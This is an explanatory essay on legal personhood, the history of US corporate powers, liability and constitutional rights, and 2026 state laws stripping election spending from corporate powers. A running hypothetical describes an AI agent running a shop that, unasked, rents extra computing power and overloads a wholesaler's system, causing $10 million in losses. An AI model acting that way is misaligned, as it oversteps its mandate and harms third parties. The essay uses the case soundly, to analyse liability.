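# Corporate personhood and liability for AI agents: what state limits on corporate powers share with proposed AI liability rules

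## What it means to be a person in law

A legal person is anything that a legal system treats as able to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Every living human being is one today, and so is a company, a city or a university. A legal person can own a house, sign a lease, bring a lawsuit and owe damages. A thing, such as a chair or a dog, can do none of this and usually belongs to a legal person. Two current American debates involve this concept. Some states have begun to deny corporations the power to spend money on elections, and legislatures are deciding who should pay when an AI system acting on its own causes harm.

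Lawyers divide legal persons into natural and artificial persons. A natural person is a human being. An artificial person is a non-human entity, such as a corporation, that the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on superintelligence and legal personality, finds this division in the vast majority of legal systems. It also cites the philosopher John Dewey's remark, made a century ago, that courts and legislators get by without any agreed theory of what a person is, and that theory has sometimes hindered them. Doing without a theory works less well when someone proposes a new kind of legal person.

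### A status apart from being human or conscious

Being human has not always been enough to make someone a person in law. Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, gives the standard examples in the survey *Legal Personhood* (2023). American law before the Civil War treated slaves as property, although they could be prosecuted for crimes and could appeal their convictions. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a husband's legal status absorbed much of his wife's.

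A legal person does not need a mind, as any corporation shows. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) distinguishes moral status from legal agency, which public discussion often confuses. Moral status concerns what others owe an entity for its own sake. Legal agency concerns whether it can hold rights, bear duties, make contracts and answer for harm. Animals may have moral status without legal agency, corporations have legal agency without moral status, and humans have both. The distinction helps Brensing's case for limited legal personhood for advanced AI, but an opponent of AI personhood can accept it just as easily.

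Contracting is a good test because it seems to require understanding. Kurki's chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) argues that an AI could make contracts without any inner experience. The other party needs to be confident that the AI will adjust its later behaviour to what it has signed. Kurki allows that a morally binding promise might require more.

Scholars disagree about whether natural persons also owe their status to law. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, hold that law creates artificial persons but only recognises natural ones, whose rights rest on facts about them such as their dignity. Kurki, following the legal theorist Neil MacCormick, replies that a human being's *legal* personhood is as much a product of law as a company's, since a legal decree can remove it. Modern human rights law forbids that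 removal but does not make it impossible. The disagreement hardly arises for companies, because no company exists without some legal act.

### The parts of the bundle

The usual definition, which Kurki calls the Orthodox View, is that a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, or has the capacity to hold them. This definition is simple but gives odd results. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. A human baby would not be a person by that test either. If rights alone are enough, the definition seems too broad, because laws against cruelty arguably give animals rights, yet few lawyers would call animals persons.

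Kurki's alternative, which he first argued for at book length in 2019, is the bundle theory. It treats personhood much as property lawyers treat ownership, as a cluster of separate entitlements and burdens. A typical person has most of them, and an entity can have some without the rest. Kurki's list begins with protections of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property and benefit from contracts, and protection from being owned. It also includes remedies, such as standing in court, the status of a crime victim, and legal recognition that a harm calls for compensation. Even a newborn has all of these. People normally gain two more with age: competence, which is the ability to change one's own legal position by deciding to, and responsibility under tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs), criminal law and the like.

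For the debates about companies and AI, four parts do most of the work:

- A *right*, in the strict sense, is a claim that someone else owes a duty to satisfy. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a right to it.
- A *duty* is what Maria has.
- A *power* is the ability to bring about a legal change on purpose, for example by signing a contract, selling a house or starting a lawsuit. It is what Kurki calls a competence.
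- *Liability* means having to answer for a debt or a harm, usually by paying.

Kurki admits that the bundle theory leaves the boundaries of personhood unclear and must explain how much of the bundle is enough. Raffael Fasel, a critic, has proposed keeping a simple test by counting only fundamental rights. That may suit a court that must decide whether a chimpanzee is a person. But a legislature can add or remove one part at a time, so a list of parts is more useful to it than a test for the whole. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, similarly describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society finds it useful to attach to an entity, with different bundles possible for different entities.

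### An infant, a company and a ship

Three familiar cases show the parts coming apart.

| | Infant | Company | Merchant ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns property | Yes, but an adult manages it | Yes | Only loosely |
| Makes contracts | An adult makes them in the infant's name | Yes, through its agents | Yes, through its captain |
| Brings lawsuits | Through a representative | Yes | No, the owners must sue |
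| Answers for harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can have an owner | No | Yes, its shareholders | Yes |

The law protects infants without giving them responsibilities. Suppose a baby inherits a house with an annual property tax. Civil-law countries generally treat the baby as the owner, while common-law countries tend to put the house in a trust for the baby's benefit. Many civil-law lawyers would say that the baby owes the tax, but nobody expects the baby to do anything about it. Kurki concludes that the duty falls on the guardian and passes to the next guardian if the first one leaves.

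A company has the active parts of legal personhood that the infant lacks. It makes binding decisions and is liable for its wrongs, although humans have to decide and sign for it. American courts have also given corporations some constitutional rights. Kurki notes that European human rights doctrine typically does not treat business corporations as holders of human or constitutional rights, even though they are legal persons. An entity can therefore have full power to trade without constitutional protection.

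The ship is the strangest of the three. Anderson (2023), in *The Sea Corporation*, shows that maritime law gave the merchant ship a legal form close to a corporation's before business corporations were common. A ship can be liable on contracts and for torts, even in some cases where its owner is not, such as when a charterer's crew was negligent. In some cases a fishing permit can "belong" to the ship, so the ship's creditors can reach it. Justice Brown wrote in a 1902 Supreme Court opinion, later quoted by a lower court in *Eagle Oil Transport Co. v. United States*, that a ship before launching is "a mere congeries of wood and iron" and afterwards acquires "a personality of her own".

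A ship's legal personality has limits. In *Steamboat Burns* (1869), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal brought in a steamboat's name because an appellant had to be a human being or a corporate or associated group of persons. State laws that let steamboats sue by name made no difference in federal court. In *Ex parte United States* (1922), a case about government vessels, the Court called a ship's personality "a fiction not a fact" and refused to use it to get around the government's immunity from suit.

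Alexander and colleagues go further and deny that such suits make a ship a person in any sense. They see a suit against a ship or a cargo as a way to reach owners who are absent or unknown. This view fits the steamboat's failed appeal, but it fits less well with the rule about charterers, under which a ship is liable for a wrong that its owner did not commit and could not be made to pay for personally. The bundle account does not require settling whether a ship is "really" a person. A ship has liability and some power to contract, but it cannot sue, and it has an owner, which no full person has.

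### Limited liability

Limited liability means that when a company cannot pay its debts, its owners lose at most what they invested. It is separate from personhood, and it protects the owners rather than the company, which remains liable for everything it owes.

Kurki's example is a vet called Mary who sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., for her practice. Suppose Mary invests $50,000, and the company later owes $300,000 and has $80,000 left. The creditors share the $80,000 and lose the rest. Mary loses her $50,000 but keeps her house. If Mary herself goes bankrupt, however, her personal creditors can get at the company, because she owns it. Limited liability also doesn't cover wrongs that Mary commits herself. Anderson finds the same division in maritime law, where shipowners could limit their liability for the captain's and crew's conduct to the value of the ship but were still fully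 liable for their own faults and contracts.

The loss that an owner avoids falls on somebody else. A bank that lends to Mary Inc. can foresee the risk and ask Mary for a personal guarantee, but a passer-by whom the company injures had no chance to bargain. Anderson considers this one of corporate law's hardest problems, and notes that maritime law has long eased it by requiring that injured strangers be paid before ordinary trade creditors.

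In the United States, states create most corporations. The founders file papers with a state office, and that state's corporation law gives the new company its powers. Congress charters only a few kinds, such as national banks. A state can attach conditions to a company's powers, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisville and Nashville Railroad Company v. Kentucky* (1902). The railroad charged $1.55 a ton to carry coal to Lebanon, Kentucky, but only $1.00 to carry it farther, to Louisville, where it competed with river boats. Kentucky's constitution prohibited such pricing without special permission, and a state court fined the company $300. The railroad objected that its charter was a contract with the state. The Supreme Court upheld the fine, reasoning that a company takes its charter subject to the state's power to regulate it in the public interest.

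### Three ways to be without liability

An entity that is not a legal person may escape liability because nobody can sue it. Partnerships and clubs were once in this position. Sturges, in *Unincorporated Associations as Parties to Actions*, found American courts nearly unanimous that, unless a statute said otherwise, such a group could neither sue nor be sued under its own name. An Alabama court explained in 1898 that a partnership "is not a person, either natural or artificial". Claimants could still sue the partners one by one, but only because there were people behind the group. AI systems are in the same legal position now. According to Alexander and colleagues, every legal system that has ruled on the matter classes them as objects, so a claimant must look for a person behind the machine.

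A legal person may also have no assets, in which case a court order to pay is worth nothing. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Mary Inc. is partly judgment-proof at $80,000, and a sunken ship is almost completely so, because its owners can limit their liability to the ship's value even after it is destroyed. Making something a legal person therefore does not by itself get anybody paid. Kurki observes that an AI system could not owe compensation in any useful sense unless it could own property. Hadfield and Koh, whose 2025 work on AI agents Brensing quotes, add that a court would have to be able to seize that property.

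A person, even a rich one, may also cause harm for which the law holds no one at fault. The baby who owns the house might knock over a lamp and burn down the neighbour's. The baby has assets and can appear in court under its own name, but it is too young for the law to hold responsible. If its guardian was careful, the law treats the fire as bad luck and the neighbour bears the loss. Much of accident law requires carelessness before it shifts a loss from one person to another. Legislatures can drop that requirement, and for some harms the law already has. Alexander and colleagues mention makers of faulty products and owners of certain animals, who may have to pay without being at fault.

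### An AI agent with a shop

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making payments or sending messages, without a human approving each one. As a running example, suppose someone gives an agent $50,000 and tells it to run a small online shop at a profit. The agent chooses the stock, signs contracts with suppliers, buys advertising and answers customers. The owner looks at the accounts once a month.

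To keep its prices below everyone else's, the agent rents extra computing power and starts checking a large wholesaler's prices many thousands of times a minute. The wholesaler, which has never dealt with the shop, loses $10 million when its ordering system fails under the load and stays down for days. Suppose that nobody told the agent to do this and that nobody involved had a particular reason to expect it.

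The agent is not a legal person, so the wholesaler cannot sue it. If the owner put the shop into a company, the wholesaler can sue the company, but it has at most a few tens of thousands of dollars in the bank. The owner may have far more money but may have done nothing that a court would call careless. The same goes for the firm that built the agent. Who should be liable to the wholesaler for the $10 million, and whose money should cover it?

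## How corporations acquired powers, liabilities and constitutional rights

If the owner of the online shop puts it into a company today, the company gets broad powers, responsibility for its own debts and some constitutional protection, and the owner gets limited liability. American law did not always provide these together. Legislatures gave corporations their powers, at first one charter at a time, and introduced limited liability unevenly. Judges held corporations liable for their employees' wrongs. The U.S. Supreme Court granted corporations some constitutional rights and refused them others.

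### Powers by special charter

A corporate power is a legal capacity to act that corporation law gives a corporation. In the early United States, people who wanted to form a corporation usually had to persuade a legislature to pass an act creating it. This act, called a charter, set the corporation's purpose and powers. Congress's 1791 charter for the first Bank of the United States let the bank make contracts, acquire property and sue in its own name. Congress was still creating some corporations this way in 1866, when it chartered the Atlantic and Pacific Railroad Company with the power to build a line from Springfield, Missouri, to the Pacific by designated routes. According to the Supreme Court in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* (1886), the company received public land and, in return, the government could use the railway for mail and troops.

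In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not alter Dartmouth College's charter in any important way without the college's consent. The British crown had chartered the college in 1769, and in 1816 the state legislature enlarged its board and gave the state a say in running it. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the records and the seal. The Court ruled for the trustees because the charter was a contract that had survived the Revolution, and the Constitution forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts.

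Justice Joseph Story, concurring in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, noted that a government could avoid this result by reserving, in the charter itself, a power to change it later. Many states then passed laws or constitutional amendments reserving a general right to alter or revoke new charters, and courts accepted these reservations with some limits. The reservations matter again now that Hawaii and Montana are withdrawing a power from corporations that already exist.

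Corporations also needed to use their powers outside their home states. In Mobile, Alabama, an agent of the Bank of Augusta, a Georgia corporation, bought a $6,000 bill of exchange (a written order to pay that sum at a later date). When the bill went unpaid, the bank sued Joseph Earle, who had endorsed it. Earle replied that a Georgia bank could not make a valid contract in Alabama, and Justice John McKinley, sitting as a trial judge, agreed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bank of Augusta v. Earle*, Story complained that McKinley had frightened "all the corporations of the country out of their proprieties", because by the same reasoning an insurer could not write a policy in another state.

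The Supreme Court reversed McKinley's ruling in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839). Chief Justice Roger Taney agreed that a corporation "must dwell in the place of its creation", but said it could still send agents elsewhere, as people do. The corporation's charter had to authorise the act, and the Georgia charter did, since it let the bank deal in bills without limiting where. The other state also had to permit the act, but Taney presumed permission from comity, the courtesy by which one state recognises another's laws, unless that state had objected. New York and Pennsylvania had objected in part by barring outside companies from writing fire insurance. Alabama had strict rules for its own banks but had never forbidden outside banks to buy bills.

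Taney wrote that a state that wanted to restrict foreign corporations (those organised in another state or country) "has but to declare its will". States thus had one way to control the corporations they created and another to control those they admitted.

### "The same powers as an individual"

Special charters took time and political connections to obtain, and they invited bribery. General incorporation laws let anyone who met fixed conditions form a corporation through a simple filing, as founders do today. Legislatures no longer had to decide whether each proposed business would benefit the public. New York passed an early law of this kind for manufacturers in 1811. Most states followed during the century, and many banned special charters in their constitutions. The Southern Pacific Railroad organised under one such law, a California statute of 1861.

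Founders still had to state a purpose. Anything a company did outside that purpose was *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", and courts could refuse to enforce it. The doctrine protected investors in a canal company, for example, from having their money spent on a brewery. It also let companies escape unfavourable contracts. In *Central Transportation Company v. Pullman's Palace Car Company* (1891), a firm that hired out railway sleeping cars had leased its whole business to Pullman for 99 years. Pullman stopped paying, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce the lease because the firm had no power to hand over the business the state had chartered it to run.

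Lawyers responded by writing purpose clauses that covered every business they could think of. States that wanted incorporation fees, above all New Jersey and then Delaware, accepted these clauses, and statutes eventually allowed a corporation to pursue any lawful business. The change was gradual, and as late as 1906 the Supreme Court wrote in *Hale v. Henkel* that a corporation could make no contract its charter did not authorise.

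The 1984 revision of the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states have adopted, gives every corporation "the same powers as an individual" to do what its business requires, unless its own articles provide otherwise. It also prevents either party to a contract from escaping it by arguing that the corporation lacked the power to make it. Limits on corporate powers now hardly matter in ordinary business, though shareholders can still ask a court to block an unauthorised act, the corporation can sue the officers responsible, and the state's attorney general can object.

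The phrase gives a corporation only an individual's capacity to buy, lend, sign and sue. It does not mention constitutional rights, and a legislature that enacted it can amend it. The decline of ultra vires shows that legislatures stopped using a form of control, not that they lost the authority to use it.

### Answering for torts and crimes

Corporations once used the limits on their powers as a defence against liability. They argued that a corporation could do only what its charter authorised and that no charter authorised a wrong, so only the employee who committed the wrong was responsible. Courts rejected this defence for torts well before they rejected it for crimes. In 1858, for example, the Supreme Court held a railroad liable for a libel in a report to its shareholders.

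In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), Justice William Day described the tort rule as well established. A corporation is liable for harm that its employee wrongfully does in the course of the job, even if the employee was reckless or disobeyed express orders. It is liable even if it did not share the employee's malice, because the employee was acting in its business and for its benefit. Day added that a corporation could be responsible even for some acts strictly outside its powers, if the employee did them while using powers the corporation did have.

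Suppose a human clerk at the online shop had carelessly overloaded the wholesaler's ordering system while doing the shop's work. This rule would make the shop's company liable for the $10 million, but it would not make the shop's owner liable as a shareholder.

Criminal liability met more resistance. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century authority on English law, wrote that a corporation could not commit treason, felony or any other crime. By the time of *New York Central*, the government's lawyers could cite prosecutions of corporations for breaking the Sabbath, publishing a libel, taking salmon illegally and causing deaths by carrying too few life preservers.

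The case concerned the price of shipping sugar. The published rate from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the period. The railroad's traffic managers agreed to refund enough to lower the price to 18 cents for a Detroit dealer, who might otherwise have shipped by water. Congress had banned such rebates. The Elkins Act of 1903 also provided that an employee's act within the scope of the job counted as the railroad's act as well as the employee's. A jury convicted the company and its assistant traffic manager. The manager was fined $6,000 in total and the company $108,000.

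The railroad argued that a fine on the company punished innocent shareholders, who had not authorised a crime and had no power to. Day answered mostly on practical grounds. Corporations carried almost all interstate commerce, and the ban on rebates had not worked while only individuals faced punishment. He wrote that holding the corporation criminally liable went "only a step farther" than the rule for torts. He accepted that there were some crimes a corporation could not commit, but did not count rebating among them.

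That explains why fining companies is useful, but it doesn't really answer the shareholders' objection. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls the decision a serious mistake because punishing one party for another's crime conflicts with the ethical basis of criminal law, though he acknowledges that federal courts have followed it ever since. The objection is much weaker when the company has to compensate a victim, because if it doesn't pay for a tort, the loss stays with someone at least as innocent as the shareholders.

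A corporation also cannot go to prison. In *United States v. Union Supply Company* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when a statute prescribed both imprisonment and a fine, a court could impose the fine alone on a corporation.

### The slow spread of limited liability

Limited liability is a charter privilege, a benefit an entity has only because the state grants it. American states granted it at different times and to different degrees. Massachusetts made shareholders in manufacturing companies personally liable for company debts until 1830. Alabama's constitution, as Taney quoted it in *Bank of Augusta*, made a bank's stockholders liable for its debts in proportion to their shares. A shareholder who owned a tenth of a bank would owe a tenth of the debts it could not pay, even if that was more than the shares had cost.

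California kept a version of proportional liability for corporations in general until 1931, and shareholders in national banks had double liability until the 1930s. If a bank failed, an investor holding shares with a face value of $1,000 could lose the shares and owe up to another $1,000. California's businesses grew under its rule for some eighty years, so corporations could do business there without full limited liability, though that protection may have made raising money easier.

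English law separated personhood from limited liability even more plainly. From 1844 a company could become a legal person by registering with the government, but its members remained liable for its debts. Parliament did not offer registered companies limited liability until 1855. A year later it reduced the minimum number of members to seven.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, showed how far the protection went in *Salomon v. A. Salomon & Co. Ltd.* (1897). Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. His wife and five of his children held one share each, giving the company the required seven shareholders. As part of the price, the company gave him £10,000 of debentures, a kind of secured debt. The business failed, and the liquidator tried to make Salomon pay the creditors himself. The judges refused because the company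 had met the statute's conditions and was therefore a separate person, responsible for its own debts. Salomon's debentures even ranked ahead of ordinary suppliers' claims because they were secured.

The reasoning did not depend on the suppliers choosing to deal with a limited company, so an injured stranger would have faced the same barrier.

### Entering federal court through the members

Corporations acquired constitutional rights differently, through court rulings that let them invoke protections against government. *Dartmouth College* gave them one such right by protecting their charters against state legislatures. Ten years earlier, the Court had considered whether a corporation could sue in federal court. The case began in 1807, when two men took boxes of silver worth $2,004 from the Bank of the United States in Savannah in a dispute over a Georgia tax. The bank sued in federal court,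 which the Constitution opened to disputes between "citizens of different states", so the judges had to decide whether a bank could be a citizen.

The lower court ruled that the bank could not sue in federal court. Justice William Johnson found its officers "so totally sunk in their corporate state of existence" that their own citizenship was irrelevant, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Circuit Court Opinions*. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809). Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that a corporation was "certainly not a citizen", but he treated the corporate name as a label for the people behind it, who were citizens of Pennsylvania suing citizens of Georgia. He relied heavily on an English case in which judges had looked past the City of London's corporate name to its members.

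In 1839 the Bank of Augusta tried to extend this reasoning. The Constitution entitles the citizens of each state to the "privileges and immunities" of citizens in the others. Alabama's citizens could buy bills of exchange, so the bank argued that its members, as citizens of Georgia, could too, even if Alabama's laws forbade it.

Taney rejected the argument because the members wanted the rights of citizens without "the liabilities of citizens". If they were individuals trading under a shared name, the bank would be an ordinary partnership, and stockholders would be liable for its debts with all their property. A corporation could therefore claim only the rights given to it as a corporation. The bank won on comity, which left Alabama free to change the outcome.

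Under *Deveaux*, a corporation's citizenship depended on the citizenship of its shareholders. A corporation with shareholders in several states was likely to share a state with its opponent, and then the federal court could not hear the case. The Supreme Court overruled *Deveaux* in 1844. From then on, according to the Federal Judicial Center, a corporation counted as a citizen of the state that had incorporated it. This made it much easier for corporations to sue and be sued in federal court.

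### What *Santa Clara* decided

The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868 after the Civil War, forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. *Santa Clara* is famous as the case that made corporations persons under the amendment. It arose from a tax dispute over California's 1879 constitution, which let most landowners, but not railroads like the Southern Pacific, subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their property. On property worth $100,000 with a $60,000 mortgage, an ordinary owner would be taxed on $40,000 and such a railroad on the full $100,000.

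The Southern Pacific had borrowed more than $30 million against its property. It refused to pay the tax, arguing among other things that the rule denied it equal protection. The federal trial court accepted this argument.

Before the hearing in the U.S. Supreme Court, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices did not want to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to "these corporations". "We are all of opinion that it does", he said. The Court then decided the case on another ground. The state tax board had included the fences beside the track in its valuation, although only county officials could assess fences. The whole assessment failed because nobody could tell how much of the total was for fences.

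Justice John Marshall Harlan's opinion expressly did not decide the constitutional questions, because the Court should not do so unless it had to. The published report nevertheless opens with a headnote declaring corporations to be persons under the equal protection clause. The Court's reporter wrote the headnote, which is not part of the opinion.

Waite had stated a view that all the justices shared, so some critics go too far when they conclude that corporate rights rest on a clerk's mistake. But he gave no reasons, and his remark covered only one clause. The justices did not decide whether California's tax rule was unlawful or which other rights a corporation might have.

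The Court gave its reasons in later cases. In *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Company v. Pennsylvania* (1888), Justice Stephen Field explained that corporations were persons under the Fourteenth Amendment because they were associations of individuals. The company still lost, because being a person under the Constitution did not give it a right to do business in Pennsylvania. The state could set terms for admitting corporations chartered elsewhere, including a fee for keeping an office there.

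### Some protections and not others

*Hale v. Henkel* arose from a federal antitrust investigation. A grand jury ordered Hale, an officer of the MacAndrews & Forbes Company, to testify and hand over company papers. He refused, invoking the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to give evidence against themselves in criminal cases, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures.

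The company lost its Fifth Amendment claim. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a corporation is "a creature of the State" that receives special privileges subject to the law, so the state may inspect how it has used them. An individual owes the state no such account. In this case the federal government wanted the papers, although the company's charter and privileges came from New Jersey. The Court replied that Congress, which regulates commerce between states, could inspect the company as if Congress had chartered it.

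The company had more protection under the Fourth Amendment. The Court described a corporation as "an association of individuals under an assumed name" and said it gave up no appropriate constitutional protection by organising. The Court found the order for papers too broad because it demanded all the company's understandings, contracts and correspondence with a number of other firms, without naming any particular contract.

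Five years later, in *Wilson v. United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officers could not get around the Fifth Amendment ruling by withholding company papers on the grounds that the papers would incriminate them personally. Both rulings have critics. An article from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argues that the basis for *Hale* no longer holds.

By the early twentieth century, corporations had a right to equal protection and could not lose property without compensation or due process. But they had no privilege against self-incrimination and did not count as citizens under the privileges and immunities clause. In 1906, the Supreme Court held in *Northwestern National Life Insurance Company v. Riggs* that the "liberty" protected by the Fourteenth Amendment belonged only to natural persons. The Court later protected corporate political spending under the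 First Amendment in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) and *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010).

In his history *We the Corporations* (2018), UCLA legal scholar Adam Winkler argues that corporations often won rights when judges looked through them to their members, while treating the corporation as a person separate from its members often had the opposite effect. This runs against the usual complaint about corporate personhood. *Deveaux* and *Bank of Augusta* fit the pattern well. The 1844 decision on citizenship fits it less well, because there the corporation gained by being treated as a unit.

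### Three theories and one objection

Lawyers have explained the corporation in three main ways. The *grant theory* holds that the state creates a corporation and decides what attributes it has. The *association theory* treats a corporation as a group of people acting under a common name. The *real entity theory* holds that an organisation has its own existence and purposes, which the law recognises rather than creates. According to *From Slaves to Synths?*, the real entity theory has appealed more to theorists and sociologists than to judges and legislators.

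*Dartmouth College* is a hard test for the grant theory because the state lost, even though the case contains the theory's best-known statement. Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", which has only the properties that its charter confers. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) remarks that earlier scholars found "talismanic meaning" in this passage. Marshall ruled against the state because he also held that the grant was a contract, although the passage alone might suggest that a legislature can alter what it creates. The grant theory explains where a corporation's powers come from but leaves open whether the state may take them back, which was the issue in dispute.

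The association theory explains *Deveaux* better. The bank's members were real people who had lost silver, so it made sense to ask which state they came from. But the theory derives the corporation's rights from its members, and Taney saw that the same reasoning would give the corporation their liabilities too. An entity with no human members could not claim rights under this theory.

In *New York Central*, the Court convicted a company of a crime that requires a purpose, but a judge could reach the same result without accepting the real entity theory or believing that companies have minds. Day spoke of *imputing* the employee's act to the employer. He also quoted a treatise by the criminal lawyer Joel Bishop, which said that if a corporation can level mountains and lay down iron tracks, "it can intend to do it". Bishop's premise was that the officers' intentions count as the corporation's.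 The rule also applies when one authorised employee breaks the law, whether or not the organisation as a whole had any such aim, which is odd if liability depends on the organisation's own will.

In his 1926 article "The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality", John Dewey argued that each theory of corporate personality had served opposite ends. Trade unions were his best example. Some lawyers had called a union a real person to make its funds liable, and others had done so to defend its independence. Lawyers had also denied that a union was anything more than its members, sometimes to weaken its bargaining and sometimes to protect its property from liability. For Dewey, "person" in law meant a bearer of rights and duties, but the word did not determine which ones. To decide that, one had to look at the consequences of assigning them.

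*Hale* supports him unusually well. Within three pages, the justices called the same company both a creature of the state and an association of individuals, and drew opposite conclusions about its rights. Their practical reasons were more consistent and didn't depend on what a corporation really is. If officers could withhold company papers, many antitrust prosecutions would fail, since only the papers could prove the illegal agreement. And the protection against unreasonable searches would mean little if the government could demand nearly all of a firm's papers at once.

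## State measures that take political spending out of corporate powers

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a corporation's independent spending on elections, meaning spending that it does not coordinate with a candidate. For the next fifteen years, most opponents of the ruling tried to eliminate that constitutional right. In 2026, Hawaii and Montana instead changed their own laws so that companies would no longer have the power to spend money on elections.

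### Earlier attempts to deny corporations rights

Copper magnates once dominated Montana's politics, and a bribery scandal accompanied the election of one of them, William Andrews Clark, to the U.S. Senate (Drew, 2026, *Montana Supreme Court dismisses constitutionality challenge to 'The Montana Plan' initiative*). In 1912 the state banned corporate spending on elections. Montana's supreme court upheld the ban even after *Citizens United*, citing the state's history of corruption. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock* (2012), a brief unsigned ruling that, according to Moore's *Transparent Election Initiative*, simply applied *Citizens United*.

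Some local governments challenged corporate rights directly. In 2002 Porter Township, in rural western Pennsylvania, adopted an ordinance declaring that corporations had no constitutional rights there. In 2006 voters in Humboldt County, California, approved a measure that denied corporations such rights and banned contributions to local campaigns by companies from outside the county. The county abandoned the measure two years later, after companies sued in federal court.

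In November 2012, a few months after Montana lost its old ban on corporate political spending, about three quarters of voters approved Initiative 166. It declared that corporations are not human beings with constitutional rights and directed state officials to work against *Citizens United*. Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* (2026) describes the initiative as largely symbolic.

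These measures had little legal effect because corporations' rights come from the federal Constitution as the Supreme Court interprets it, and a state or county cannot overrule that interpretation. Porter Township could not have changed corporate powers either, because Pennsylvania grants them. Initiative 166 directed officials on what to argue for, but it did not change what any company could lawfully do.

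An amendment to the federal Constitution would overrule the Court. The campaign group Move to Amend has proposed one, the We the People Amendment, which would end the doctrines that a corporation is a constitutional person and that spending money is a form of speech. By August 2024, 22 states and 842 local governments had called for some amendment against *Citizens United*. But an amendment normally needs the support of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and none has come close.

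### From rights to powers

Tom Moore, a former Federal Election Commission lawyer now at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, proposed that states remove political spending from the powers they grant corporations. He set out the plan in a September 2025 paper, *The Corporate Power Reset That Makes Citizens United Irrelevant*, which he later attached to his *Testimony Presented Before the Minnesota House Commerce Finance and Policy Committee* (2026). Legal scholars Joseph Leahy, Vincent Buccola and David Simpson had already developed parts of the theory, and Moore turned it into model legislation.

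Moore argues that a right to do something matters only to someone who has the power to do it. A court ruling that people had a right to fly, for example, would not enable them to fly by flapping their arms. In his reading, the Supreme Court has considered only corporations whose home states had already given them the power to spend on politics, and has never decided whether a state must give them that power. Opponents call this a word game, and the courts have not yet ruled on it.

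Moore relies on three provisions that he finds in almost every state's law. The state may amend its corporation statute at any time, and amendments apply to existing corporations as well as new ones. A corporation from another state may not exercise any power there that a local corporation lacks. Because of the third provision, the plan doesn't depend on Delaware, where 341 of the Fortune 500 companies are incorporated. A company that moved its charter to Delaware to escape a Montana law would be a foreign corporation in Montana, subject to the same restriction.

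Much of the paper is about how to word such a law so that it survives a hostile court. Moore points out that courts can delete part of a statute but cannot write a new one. If a legislature gave corporations all powers except political spending, a court that objected could delete the exception, and corporations would have every power. Moore therefore advises legislators to revoke all corporate powers and then grant them again under a new definition that leaves out political spending. A further clause prevents the old, broader grant from coming back if a court strikes down part of the law. He also includes a statement in his model text that it is better for corporations to have no powers at all than to have political ones.

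### What Hawaii changed

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) became Act 11 when Governor Josh Green signed it on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Act amends Hawaii's separate statutes for business corporations, nonprofits, credit unions, cooperatives, limited partnerships, limited liability companies and several other kinds of organisation. Much the same clauses appear in most of these statutes.

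The clause on legal status makes a corporation's existence "a conditional grant of legal status by this State", which the state may withdraw completely at any time. This adds little to existing law, since Hawaii's constitution already makes every grant of special privileges revocable. The clause's main use is probably to block the contract argument that won the *Dartmouth College* case.

The central change is to the general grant of powers, which in Hawaii, as in many states, gave a corporation "the same powers as an individual" to do whatever its business required. The legislature kept that phrase but put it inside a definition of "artificial-person powers", which excludes any power to engage directly or indirectly in election or ballot-issue activity. Corporations keep their other usual powers, such as suing, owning property, making contracts, borrowing, hiring people and giving to charity.

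Election activity means paying or giving money or anything else of value to help or oppose a candidate, party or political committee. The definition of a candidate comes from the state's campaign-finance law, which deals with state and county offices. Ballot-issue activity means paying or giving anything of value to help or oppose a question that officials have formally certified or submitted to voters. Neither election activity nor ballot-issue activity includes lobbying legislators about a bill.

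Suppose the company that owns the online shop is a Hawaii corporation. After July 2027 it may still advertise its goods, give $1,000 to a food bank and hire a lobbyist to argue against a new business tax. But it may not give $1,000 to a candidate who opposes the tax, or pay for an advertisement against a county charter amendment on the ballot. The company's owner may do both with personal money.

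Without an exemption, a news company's election editorial might count as something of value to a candidate. Act 11 exempts "bona fide" news stories, commentary and editorials. The exemption covers broadcasters and print or online periodicals, including blogs, unless a candidate, party or political committee owns or controls the outlet. A newspaper company can therefore endorse a candidate, but a supermarket cannot buy space in the newspaper to do so. It is less clear whether the supermarket could publish its endorsement on its own blog, which would depend on how a court interpreted "bona fide" commentary.

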